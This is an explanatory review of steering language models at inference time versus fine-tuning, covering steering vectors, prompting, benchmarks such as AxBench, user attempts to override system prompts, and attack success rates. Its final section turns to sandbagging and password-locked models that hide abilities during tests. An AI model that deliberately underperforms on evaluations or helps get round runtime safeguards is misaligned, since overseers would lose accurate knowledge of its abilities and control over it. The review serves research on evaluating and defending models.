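# Steering Model Behaviour at Inference Time Instead of Retraining

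## Changing a model's behaviour in its weights or while it runs

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) set during training. Few developers release a model straight after its first round of training, because they want it to follow instructions, keep to a certain tone and turn down certain requests. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, or they can leave the weights alone and intervene at inference time, when the trained model is producing output. Inference-time tools range from an extra sentence in the input to a filter applied to the finished answer.

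Researchers often call this kind of control "steering", but definitions vary. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning as steering too, whereas *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) limits the word to edits to the numbers inside the network. These tools are attractive because most need little or no training, and whoever made the change can switch it off between requests. It is much less clear how closely they can match fine-tuning, and with what drawbacks.

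### The path of a token

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who wrote *The Origin of Species*. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how software first joins the question to the system prompt, a standing text that sets the model's role and tone and comes before anything the user types. The software then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers.

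These vectors pass up through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more in the standard design, the transformer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, picture a stream running upwards from each token. Every layer reads the vector in the stream, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. An activation is the vector that the model has computed at a given layer for a given token. Since the layers themselves work by addition, an outsider can add something too. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations, usually taken from the contrast between text that shows a behaviour and text that does not. The person steering multiplies it by a number, the steering strength, and adds it at a chosen layer:

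new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

After its final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. In the textbook's example, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. Adding 0.69 to the logit of "the" doubles its value before the division, which raises its probability to about 0.50 and lowers that of "all" to 0.33. This makes "the" the most likely next token without changing anything inside the network.

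A sampling rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. That token is added to the input, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the response. Because each token depends on the text before it, intervening on one token can alter everything after it.

Someone who wants to change the outcome without touching the weights has five places to do it.

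| Place | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone adds an instruction or worked examples to the input |
| Activations | A steering vector, or some other edit, shifts the numbers inside the network |
| Logits | An outside score raises or lowers the chances of particular next tokens |
| Finished candidates | The model writes several answers and a scoring system keeps one |
| Result | A runtime monitor reads the text, or the activations behind it, and can block, reroute or flag |

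Methods that use an outside score to adjust the logits or choose among candidates are commonly called guided decoding. Unlike the other tools, a runtime monitor can stop the model's answer from reaching the user without improving it. Some monitors also read the input, so they can act before the model writes anything.

These techniques are older than today's chatbots. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues controlled generated text by changing a model's internal states, and by 2021 several groups were adjusting next-token probabilities instead. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues created steering vectors in 2023 from the difference between a model's activations on opposing prompts. A year later Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many examples to get a more stable direction. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced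 Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for harmful content. Interest in steering has grown quickly. In a keyword count of conference abstracts, Ostermann and colleagues found 3 on steering in 2020 and 188 in 2025, compared with 1,795 on prompting in 2025.

### Fine-tuning in its main forms

Supervised fine-tuning continues the original training on a chosen set of texts. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses and adjust the weights so that the model gives each token of those responses a higher probability.

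In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements as a score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, a set of Stanford notes on a talk by Archit Sharma, RLHF is more complex and more prone to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended, while DPO depends heavily on the quality and coverage of its pairs. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can use the check itself as the reward.

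All of these can update every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and computation. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces this by freezing a weight matrix *W* and training two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes *xW* + *xAB* instead of *xW*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, *A* has 8 columns and *B* has 8 rows, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can merge *AB* into *W* permanently without slowing the model, or keep several additions and swap them in and out. LoRA therefore doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between changing weights and steering at inference time, because it changes the weights but can be removed almost as easily as a steering vector.

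### Prompting as the baseline

Anyone who can type can prompt a model, without training it or having access to its weights. Prompting works well because instruction tuning has already taught the model to follow instructions. There is little reason to use a method that needs data, engineering and access to the activations unless it works better than a few sentences of plain English.

Steering vectors have had trouble matching prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the two at three levels of detail. Prompting scores about 3.0 on the benchmark's combined measure at every level. Activation steering can match or beat it when the target behaviour is broad, but falls well behind as the target gets more specific. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) explain such gaps by noting that a prompt acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others,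 a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. They trained a method called PSR to imitate this pattern, and it compared well with prompting on two kinds of test.

Counting side effects changes the comparison. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They used each method to make the model's answers express a given concept. A second language model graded the results from 0 to 2, and eleven other measures tracked side effects, including changes in fluency, mathematics, social bias and how often the model answered harmful requests. No form of activation steering beat prompting at expressing the concept on either model without also doing more damage overall.

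In the smaller model, prompts that a language model wrote for each concept raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the answers' relevance to the question, also graded from 0 to 2, by 0.11. The version of PSR that acts on all layers gained 1.31 in concept score and lost 0.48 in relevance, while LoRA gained 1.08 and lost 0.30. A fixed prompt template gained only 0.77 and lost 0.30, so the prompting baseline's performance depends on who or what writes the prompt.

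The overall damage score weights its eleven parts equally, and a user who cares mostly about the concept might still choose PSR. Both models are also small and date from 2024, so the ranking may not carry over to the largest systems.

Prompting also has weaknesses. Developers can't directly set how strongly a prompt affects the model, and small changes in wording can change the result. A more serious problem for a safeguard is that the model receives the developer's instruction in the same stream of text as the user's messages, and the user can write text that works against it.

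### Eight criteria from the literature

Ostermann and colleagues compare steering with the older methods on eight criteria. Reliability means that behaviour stays stable over repeated trials and similar inputs, and generalisation means that the change carries over to situations absent from training. Specificity means that the change does not affect unrelated behaviour. Compute efficiency and data efficiency concern the computing resources and examples a method needs. Composability means that several changes can be combined without interfering with each other. Usability is how easy the method is to apply, and reversibility is how easy the change is to undo.

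Steering methods can be grouped by where the vector comes from. Difference-based methods take the difference between the model's activations on contrasting texts, and optimisation-based methods learn the intervention in a small training run. Dictionary-based methods use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. In the ratings below, a plus marks a strength commonly demonstrated in the literature, a minus marks a regular limitation or drawback, and a zero marks mixed or thin evidence.

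| Criterion | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | Prompting | Difference-based steering | Optimisation-based steering | Dictionary-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | + | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
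| Reversibility | − | + | + | + | + |

The researchers based these judgements on other people's papers and call them "indicative rather than definitive". Some are open to dispute. Full fine-tuning gets a minus for reversibility, which is a little harsh because a developer who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore them. The plus for specificity in the difference-based column rests partly on a loss of only 2 to 4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But when Yang and colleagues ran DiffMean, a method of this type, on the smaller Gemma model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 and cut fluency by 0.26. The plus is therefore generous, at least if a steering vector should preserve fluency.

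### Four tests for a tool

The eight criteria also don't cover whether a method holds up against someone trying to defeat it, or who is able to use it. A fuller assessment needs to test a method's reliability, its effect on capability, its resistance to circumvention, and the access it requires.

Reliability is how often the tool produces the intended behaviour, and how much that varies between inputs. Reliability failures are accidents that happen without an attacker, when an input is unlike the examples used to build the tool. Yang and colleagues created such a case by switching from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. DiffMean's gain in the concept score stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61, which a check on the target behaviour alone would have missed.

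The effect on capability is the difference between the model's score on an unrelated task with the tool off and its score with the tool on. This effect depends a good deal on the strength of the steering. Miehling and colleagues varied the strength of a method that makes a small model attend more closely to its instructions. Increasing the strength improved instruction-following up to a point, after which instruction-following got worse and the quality of the answers fell further. With weak steering, Yang and colleagues saw some unrelated scores rise slightly.

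Resistance to circumvention is how well a safeguard holds up when someone deliberately tries to defeat it. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model ends up answering. Reliability on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to this rate, because attackers look for inputs that work. If a safeguard fails on one attempt in a thousand, an ordinary user may never see it fail, but someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse the input that worked. The rate also depends on the attacker, so a low rate against a fixed list of known jailbreaks is weaker evidence of resistance than the same rate against skilled people with time and a reason to succeed.

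A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the figure means little without the false positive rate. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or reroutes. Even a low rate affects many harmless requests, because they vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and a filter wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it stops 9,999 harmless requests to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those 100 could cause.

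The last test is how much access someone has to the model. A model's developer has its weights and can use every tool described so far. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that builds a product on a model, often someone else's, may only be able to reach the model through the developer's servers. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights, the deployer can run a copy and edit its activations. With a closed-weight model, the deployer can always write prompts and filter outputs, but can do more only if the developer's interface allows it.

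Access to a model's weights also makes runtime safeguards easier to avoid. A downloaded model includes its fine-tuning, which is stored in the weights. A steering vector or runtime monitor is separate from the weights, so it offers no protection unless the person running the copy turns it on.

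## A contest on 500 concepts between steering vectors, prompts and fine-tuning

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested steering vectors on a few small tasks, and seldom compared them with prompts and fine-tuning on the same test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on 500 concepts. The task was to make a model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests without spoiling the answers. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came next, and most steering vectors were far behind. Several newer methods have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench, but they tend to be slower or give less relevant answers.

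### Where the vectors come from

The simplest method in the contest is difference-in-means, or DiffMean. A researcher runs two sets of texts through the model, one with the concept and one without, and records the activation *h* of every token at a chosen layer. The steering vector *w* is the difference between the two averages:

*w* = mean of *h* over texts with the concept − mean of *h* over texts without it

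The researcher then scales *w* to a length of 1 and adds it in the usual way, with α as the steering strength:

*h* → *h* + α*w*

If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) and (2, 1), the difference would be (3, 0) and *w* would be (1, 0). A strength of 4 would then move an activation of (2, 3) to (6, 3).

Wu, Arora and colleagues invented ReFT-r1 for the benchmark. It keeps the model's weights frozen and trains *w* until the model, with *w* added, gives a high probability to example answers that contain the concept. The same vector also has to detect the concept. Multiplying *w* by a token's activation, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. During training, the highest scores in a text determine how much of *w* to add, and a penalty pushes the other scores towards zero. After training, ReFT-r1 steers with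 *h* + α*w*, like difference-in-means.

A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of the concept. One half of this network turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the other half rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature. Any of these directions can serve as a steering vector, but it is hard to know what each feature stands for. AxBench used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, with labels that a language model had written for the website Neuronpedia. The 500 concepts came from the same labels, which gave the autoencoders some advantage if the labels were right.

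### How the contest worked

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and 9B models, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the others.

For the prompting entry, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. The fine-tuning entries were full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning). LoReFT, the best of the three on AxBench, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of matrices that modify the activations of the input. It is therefore also an inference-time edit, though a more complex one than adding a vector.

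The test used ten everyday instructions per concept, with answers of up to 128 tokens. The researchers tried each steering vector at 14 strengths, using five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to score it. They made no such adjustment for prompts or fine-tuned models, which gave the vectors an advantage.

A language model judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

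score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. Any zero makes the whole score zero, so a model gets nothing for repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" forever or for giving a good answer that leaves the concept out.

In practice, the highest achievable score is closer to 1.5 than to 2, because the judge rarely gave full marks for fluency. Heyman and Vandeputte broke down the scores for prompting and eight steering methods, and found that average fluency was between 0.94 and 1.13 for each. An answer with full marks for everything else and 1 for fluency scores exactly 1.5.

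### Good detectors that steer badly

Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher reading to a text with the concept than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over both models and both layers.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
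|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Model size had a large effect on steering scores that the averages don't show. On the 2B model, prompting averaged about 0.71, not far above full fine-tuning at 0.68 (tested on only 20 concepts because of limited resources) or ReFT-r1 at 0.57. On the 9B model, prompting rose to 1.07, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 both fell slightly. Most of prompting's lead therefore comes from the larger model, probably because it is better at following instructions.

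The order reverses for detection, where difference-in-means beats prompting, but only by 0.013. The detection task also seems fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, and developers also use such probes as runtime monitors. In this contest, the probe detected concepts almost perfectly, but its weights made a nearly useless steering vector. The sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. When the researchers used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

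A detector only needs a direction that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. That direction can reflect anything that tends to accompany the concept, whether or not the model uses it when writing, so adding the direction to the activations may not make the model express the concept. Doing so also adds everything else the vector contains, such as a topic or a writing style.

AxBench's training examples made this problem likely. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without, so the difference between their averages probably includes the difference between the two models' styles. AxBench also reused the same examples without the concept for different concepts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports a median similarity of 0.73 between difference-in-means vectors built from AxBench data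 for concepts of the same genre (ordinary text, code or mathematics), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If each vector is the sum of a common part and, at right angles to it, a part specific to its concept, the common part accounts for 73% of the squared length, so a vector meant for apple trees would consist largely of something unrelated to them.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this explanation on ten AxBench concepts. They built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. A vector based on averages scored 0.565 when built from the natural set and 0.306 when built from the skewed one. When they removed the topic's direction from the skewed vector, its score rose to 0.583.

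Xenos and colleagues' method needs no topic labels. It compares the target concept with many others and keeps only the directions along which the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. On Gemma-2 9B it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for plain difference-in-means and 1.03 for prompting. Contamination therefore seems to explain about two thirds of the gap between difference-in-means and prompting in that experiment. The scores aren't directly comparable with AxBench's because the judge and settings were different, but 23 human raters who read 296 of the answers ranked the methods in the same order as the judge.

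### Better training for vectors

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of earlier learned vectors to how they were trained. Methods like ReFT-r1 train a vector to reproduce example answers. Reference-free preference steering, or RePS, trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Training raises the probability of the answer with the concept, relative to the plain one, when the vector *w* is added. It also teaches that the plain answer should become the more likely one when the part of an activation that points along *w* is removed.

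RePS is called reference-free because, unlike DPO and many other preference methods, it doesn't keep the trained model close to the original. The original model assigns a very low probability to mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so staying close to it would work against the steering.

At layer 20 of the 9B model, the RePS vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and 1.075 for prompting. Only part of the improvement over ReFT-r1 came from the new objective. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained a vector with the old objective, but varied its strength randomly during training and searched carefully for good settings. That vector scored 0.788, so these changes account for 60% of the improvement.

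They then tested larger models on 100 concepts, with answers of up to 768 tokens. On Gemma-3 27B, the vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547. The vector's score was about 82% of prompting's on this model and 83% on the 9B model, so RePS narrowed the gap that earlier vectors had left, but the gap did not close as models grew. Fine-tuning did worse on the 27B model. LoRA trained with the same objective scored 0.982 and LoReFT scored 0.436, though the researchers caution that a wider search for settings might help both. Fine-tuning therefore does not always outperform steering vectors, as it did in the original ranking.

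### Keeping a concept out when the user wants it in

A steering vector can also suppress a concept if its strength is negative. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared this with a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. In their main suppression test, prompting was clearly better, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 for steering on the 27B model.

The result changed when users explicitly tried to override the system prompt. The researchers tested this with 20 simple rules that a deployer might set for the form of an answer, and used a program to check compliance. The vector scores below are for the better of the two layers tested in the smaller models.

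| Model | System prompt | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The prompt's score falls steadily with size because a larger model is better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones. A user can't tell the model to ignore a vector in the same way, since the vector is not part of the text. Placing the system prompt after the user's message weakened the defence further on the three larger models. Against another type of attack, with much longer inputs, a system prompt in that later position did about as well as the vector on the 12B model, but the model tended to reveal the prompt's contents.

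This is the best argument for steering vectors in the AxBench line of work, but the attacks were not very demanding. The attackers wrote inputs to defeat an instruction, and the researchers reused those inputs against the vector. An attacker who knew about the vector and searched for inputs that overcame it might do better.

### Newer methods that pass prompting

Computing a new vector for each request can improve on a fixed one. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a network that takes the user's request and a written description of the concept and produces a matching vector. It performs about as well as prompting on concepts it was trained on, but does worse on new ones.

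PSR, which imitates the uneven effect of a prompt across tokens, does better. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the version acting on all layers beat prompting on both Gemma models. On the 2B model, it did so by expressing the concept more strongly, with a concept score of 1.06 against 0.72 for prompting, but relevance to the question fell from 1.76 to 1.43. Both differences were smaller on the 9B model, where the concept score rose from 1.06 with prompting to 1.20 with PSR and relevance fell from 1.86 to 1.74.

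FLAS has the highest scores so far. Jin, Deng and colleagues trained it on roughly 16,000 concepts in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026). It is a small network that takes an activation and a description of the concept and calculates which direction to move the activation. For each token, it takes three short steps, recalculating the direction after each move. The direction can therefore change between steps and differ between tokens, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token the same way. With only one step, the score on the 2B model fell from 1.015 to 0.837.

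The scores below are all for layer 20 and for concepts that the method saw in training.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

FLAS also works on concepts it wasn't trained on, scoring 1.015 on the 2B model compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B model the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. That lead is too small to mean much, because Jin and colleagues estimate that an average over 100 concepts can be off by about 0.04 on the smaller model, and the error on the larger one is probably similar. They also took the prompting scores from earlier papers instead of running the prompts themselves, and they allowed FLAS up to 256 tokens, compared with 128 in AxBench,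 which gave the concept more room to appear.

A high score doesn't always mean a better answer either, since none of the judge's three marks is for accuracy. In one example, a user asks why stars are visible in the countryside but not in the city, and the concept is "numerical references or identifiers". The prompted model gave a sensible explanation of light pollution without figures and scored 0. FLAS produced a muddled paragraph that mentioned 181,000 artificial lights, $1,200 in environmental damage and 75 rural stars, and scored 1.2.

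HyperSteer, PSR and FLAS were among the methods that failed to beat prompting once Yang and colleagues counted side effects. In the same tests, trained vectors tended to strike a better balance than vectors computed from simple averages. Prompting and steering can also be combined. On a separate test of formatting instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte raised Gemma-2 9B's accuracy from 85.7% with a prompt alone to 93.1% by adding a single-layer PSR, with almost no change in coherence.

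### A defence of sparse autoencoders

The poor result for sparse autoencoders may be due as much to their labels as to their features. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Steering with a mislabelled feature will bring in the wrong concept and score zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and matched features to the tags they predicted best, such as "baseball". They also filtered out features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. With these labels, steering on Gemma-2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several of the websites. When they sampled the old Neuronpedia labels instead,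 the scores were similar to the original ones.

This is a good case against dismissing the features, but the test differed from AxBench's. Tags like "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with them. The researchers also used other layers and chose each feature's strength from 20 instructions, where AxBench had used five. The new features nearly matched prompting on the concept score, so most of the remaining gap is in fluency and relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

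They also raise doubts about the judge, which sometimes gave a concept mark of 0 to an answer that clearly contained the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people mark somewhat more generously, but found no clear bias towards any method.

### Is steering cheaper?

People often recommend steering vectors because they need few resources to run. In the blog post *On representation steering*, Wu (2025), the lead author of AxBench, questions how much this matters. For every token in a conversation, a transformer stores some numbers at each layer, which it uses when processing later tokens. A steering prompt takes up the same share of this store as it does of the conversation, so a 100-token prompt takes up roughly 2.5% in a conversation of 4,096 tokens. The estimates below are for a typical model with 7 billion weights and a conversation of that length.

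| Tool | Extra memory | Extra computation per new token |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | about 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Steering vector | 0.02% | 0.00019% |
| LoRA with rank 8, at one layer | 0.39% | 0.003% |

Wu's figures for a prompt's computation vary within the post, but at this length they are all well below 1%. A vector uses about a hundredth of the prompt's memory, but switching to it would save only around 2% of the total. In a 512-token conversation, a 400-token prompt makes up 78% of the tokens, so the percentage saved is larger, but the total is also small. Merging a LoRA into the weights removes its small overhead, but is impractical for a service that has to switch between many LoRAs.

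Preparation also takes little money or computation. AxBench's examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost less than one cent. Training ReFT-r1 takes about 666 trillion calculations per concept. Jin and colleagues point out that AxBench's prompts also require computation that is easy to overlook, because another model has to write each one. Writing a prompt by hand avoids this.

Some of the steering methods that match or beat prompting slow the model noticeably. On the same hardware, Jin and colleagues found that difference-in-means and sparse autoencoder features caused no measurable slowdown. HyperSteer more than tripled the time the model needed to process its input, but added almost no delay after that. FLAS made each new token take 52% longer on the 2B model and 39% longer on the 9B model. The researchers expect better software to roughly halve these delays. RePS vectors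 and PSR should slow the model less, since they add only simple arithmetic at each layer. Even where steering takes less compute than a prompt, the difference is usually too small to decide between them. Finer control over strength and better resistance to users who try to override a rule are stronger reasons to choose steering.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The original contest used models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The follow-up used 27 billion, which is still far from the most capable systems. Since prompting gained so much between 2B and 9B, it may well have an even bigger lead in those systems, although the override test suggests that it also becomes easier for users to override as models grow.

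AxBench's concepts are another limitation. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* criticises them as narrow and not organised by subject or level of detail. Few deployers need a chatbot that mentions apple trees in every answer. AxBench also does not test knowledge, reasoning or safety, so it would not show whether a vector made the model worse at mathematics or more willing to help with something dangerous.

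Adding a concept to an answer is a different task from making a model honest, getting it to refuse harmful requests, or bringing out an ability it has learned to hide. Whether a vector can replace a change to the weights in those tasks is a separate question. Nobody in the main contest tried to undo the steering, and the rules in the override test were harmless. AxBench's rankings are therefore good evidence about controlling the content of an answer, but weak evidence about which method to trust as a safeguard.

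## Recovering deliberately hidden abilities by steering and by fine-tuning

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and the test result will be too low if a model has an ability but doesn't show it. Fine-tuning is the usual way to bring out a hidden ability. Work from 2026 shows that steering can do this too, at least for multiple-choice questions and for models whose abilities researchers have hidden on purpose, although until recently it seemed unable to. The result depends a lot on whether the edit pushes every activation the same way or adjusts to the input.

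### A fixed push and one that depends on the input

Much of a transformer consists of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input *h* by a weight matrix *W* and adds a fixed vector *b*, called the bias, to give *Wh* + *b*. Adding a steering vector *v* to this output gives *Wh* + (*b* + *v*), the same result as if training had changed the bias from *b* to *b* + *v*. A steering vector that acts on every token is therefore equivalent to a very small weight change. LoRA normally leaves the bias unchanged and adds *BAh*, which depends on *h* (this is the same kind of product as *xAB*, with the input written on the right).

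Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The steering vector (0, 2) adds 2 to the second number of every activation, so (3, 1) becomes (3, 3) and (0, 1) becomes (0, 3). A rank-one LoRA can instead add the first number to the second, so (3, 1) becomes (3, 4) and (0, 1) does not change.

A LoRA can thus treat two inputs differently at the layer where it acts, which a fixed vector cannot do unless the developer switches it on only when needed. Adding the same vector to both inputs' activations can still affect the final answers differently, because later parts of the network are nonlinear.

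### Where steering can match a weight update

In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (November 2025), Adila and Cooper of the Sprocket Lab in Wisconsin worked out which weight changes steering can imitate at different points in a network. Each layer, or block, of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the stream of activations, which bypasses it unchanged.

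Steering just before the MLP can roughly imitate changes to the two matrices applied to the MLP's input, but generally not changes to the matrix that produces its output. Steering just after the MLP can in principle reproduce any change to that output, but it can't alter the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. In one model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the whole block's output. This is a rough guide to what such steering misses, since it compares the sizes of the outputs, not the changes fine-tuning makes to them. Steering after the whole block can change everything the block passes on.

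In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small edits to the activations at the end of each block. On average, these edits came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Each edit was calculated from the current activation, much as in a LoRA, rather than being a fixed vector.

Even these edits can't reproduce every weight change, though they can do some things that fine-tuning can't. Suppose a block takes a number *x* and outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The block turns 2 into 4 and leaves −1 unchanged. Now suppose we want the output to be 2*x* + *F*(*x*), which would turn 2 into 6 and −1 into −2.

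- Fine-tuning the weight on *F* can't change the result for −1, because *F*(−1) is 0.
- Multiplying the block's output would require a factor of 1.5 for the first input and 2 for the second.
- Halving *F* by fine-tuning and then doubling the output by steering gives 6 and −2.

Adila and colleagues trained steering and fine-tuning changes together and improved on either one alone by up to 3.8%, but only when they stopped the two from learning the same thing.

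### One formula and a shared trade-off

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors as members of one family:

new output = (*W* + *m*₁Δ*W*)*h* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*)

Here Δ*W* and Δ*b* are the changes to the weights and the bias, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ set their strengths. Fine-tuning a layer changes both *W* and *b*, LoRA changes *W*, and a steering vector changes *b*. This form gives a LoRA an adjustable strength, like a steering vector's, so the same test can be used for all three methods.

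The test uses pairs of answers to the same question, one with the wanted trait and one with its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. Utility depends on their combined probability, which falls if the model starts to produce nonsense. Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, giving a ratio of 3 and a total of 0.04. If stronger steering changes them to 0.009 and 0.001, the ratio rises to 9 but the total falls to 0.01. The steering has strengthened the preference for the trait but made the model less likely to give either sensible answer.

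All three kinds of edit produced similar curves. Preference rose steadily at low strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong edits push activations outside the region the rest of the network learned to handle. Their formula fits the curves closely, but for preference it has nine adjustable numbers, so the fit is only modest evidence for that explanation.

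They also compared training methods, including their own, SPLIT, on ten AxBench concepts. SPLIT increases preference while keeping both answers in a pair likely. The table gives overall scores for Gemma-2 9B on a scale from 0 to 2.

| How the researchers obtained the edit | Fine-tuning one layer | LoRA | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | not applicable | not applicable | 1.06 |
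| Training on example answers | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

The training method made more difference than the type of edit, but in this task pushing the model in the same direction works for almost every question. Recovering a hidden ability is different because the right answer changes with each question, and no fixed vector could contain all the answers. Steering can only succeed if the model still works out the answer internally and something simple stops it from giving that answer.

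### Models with a known hidden ability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It is hard to study in ordinary models because researchers don't know how well those models can perform. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows the model's true ability, so researchers can measure how much of that ability a method recovers without the password.

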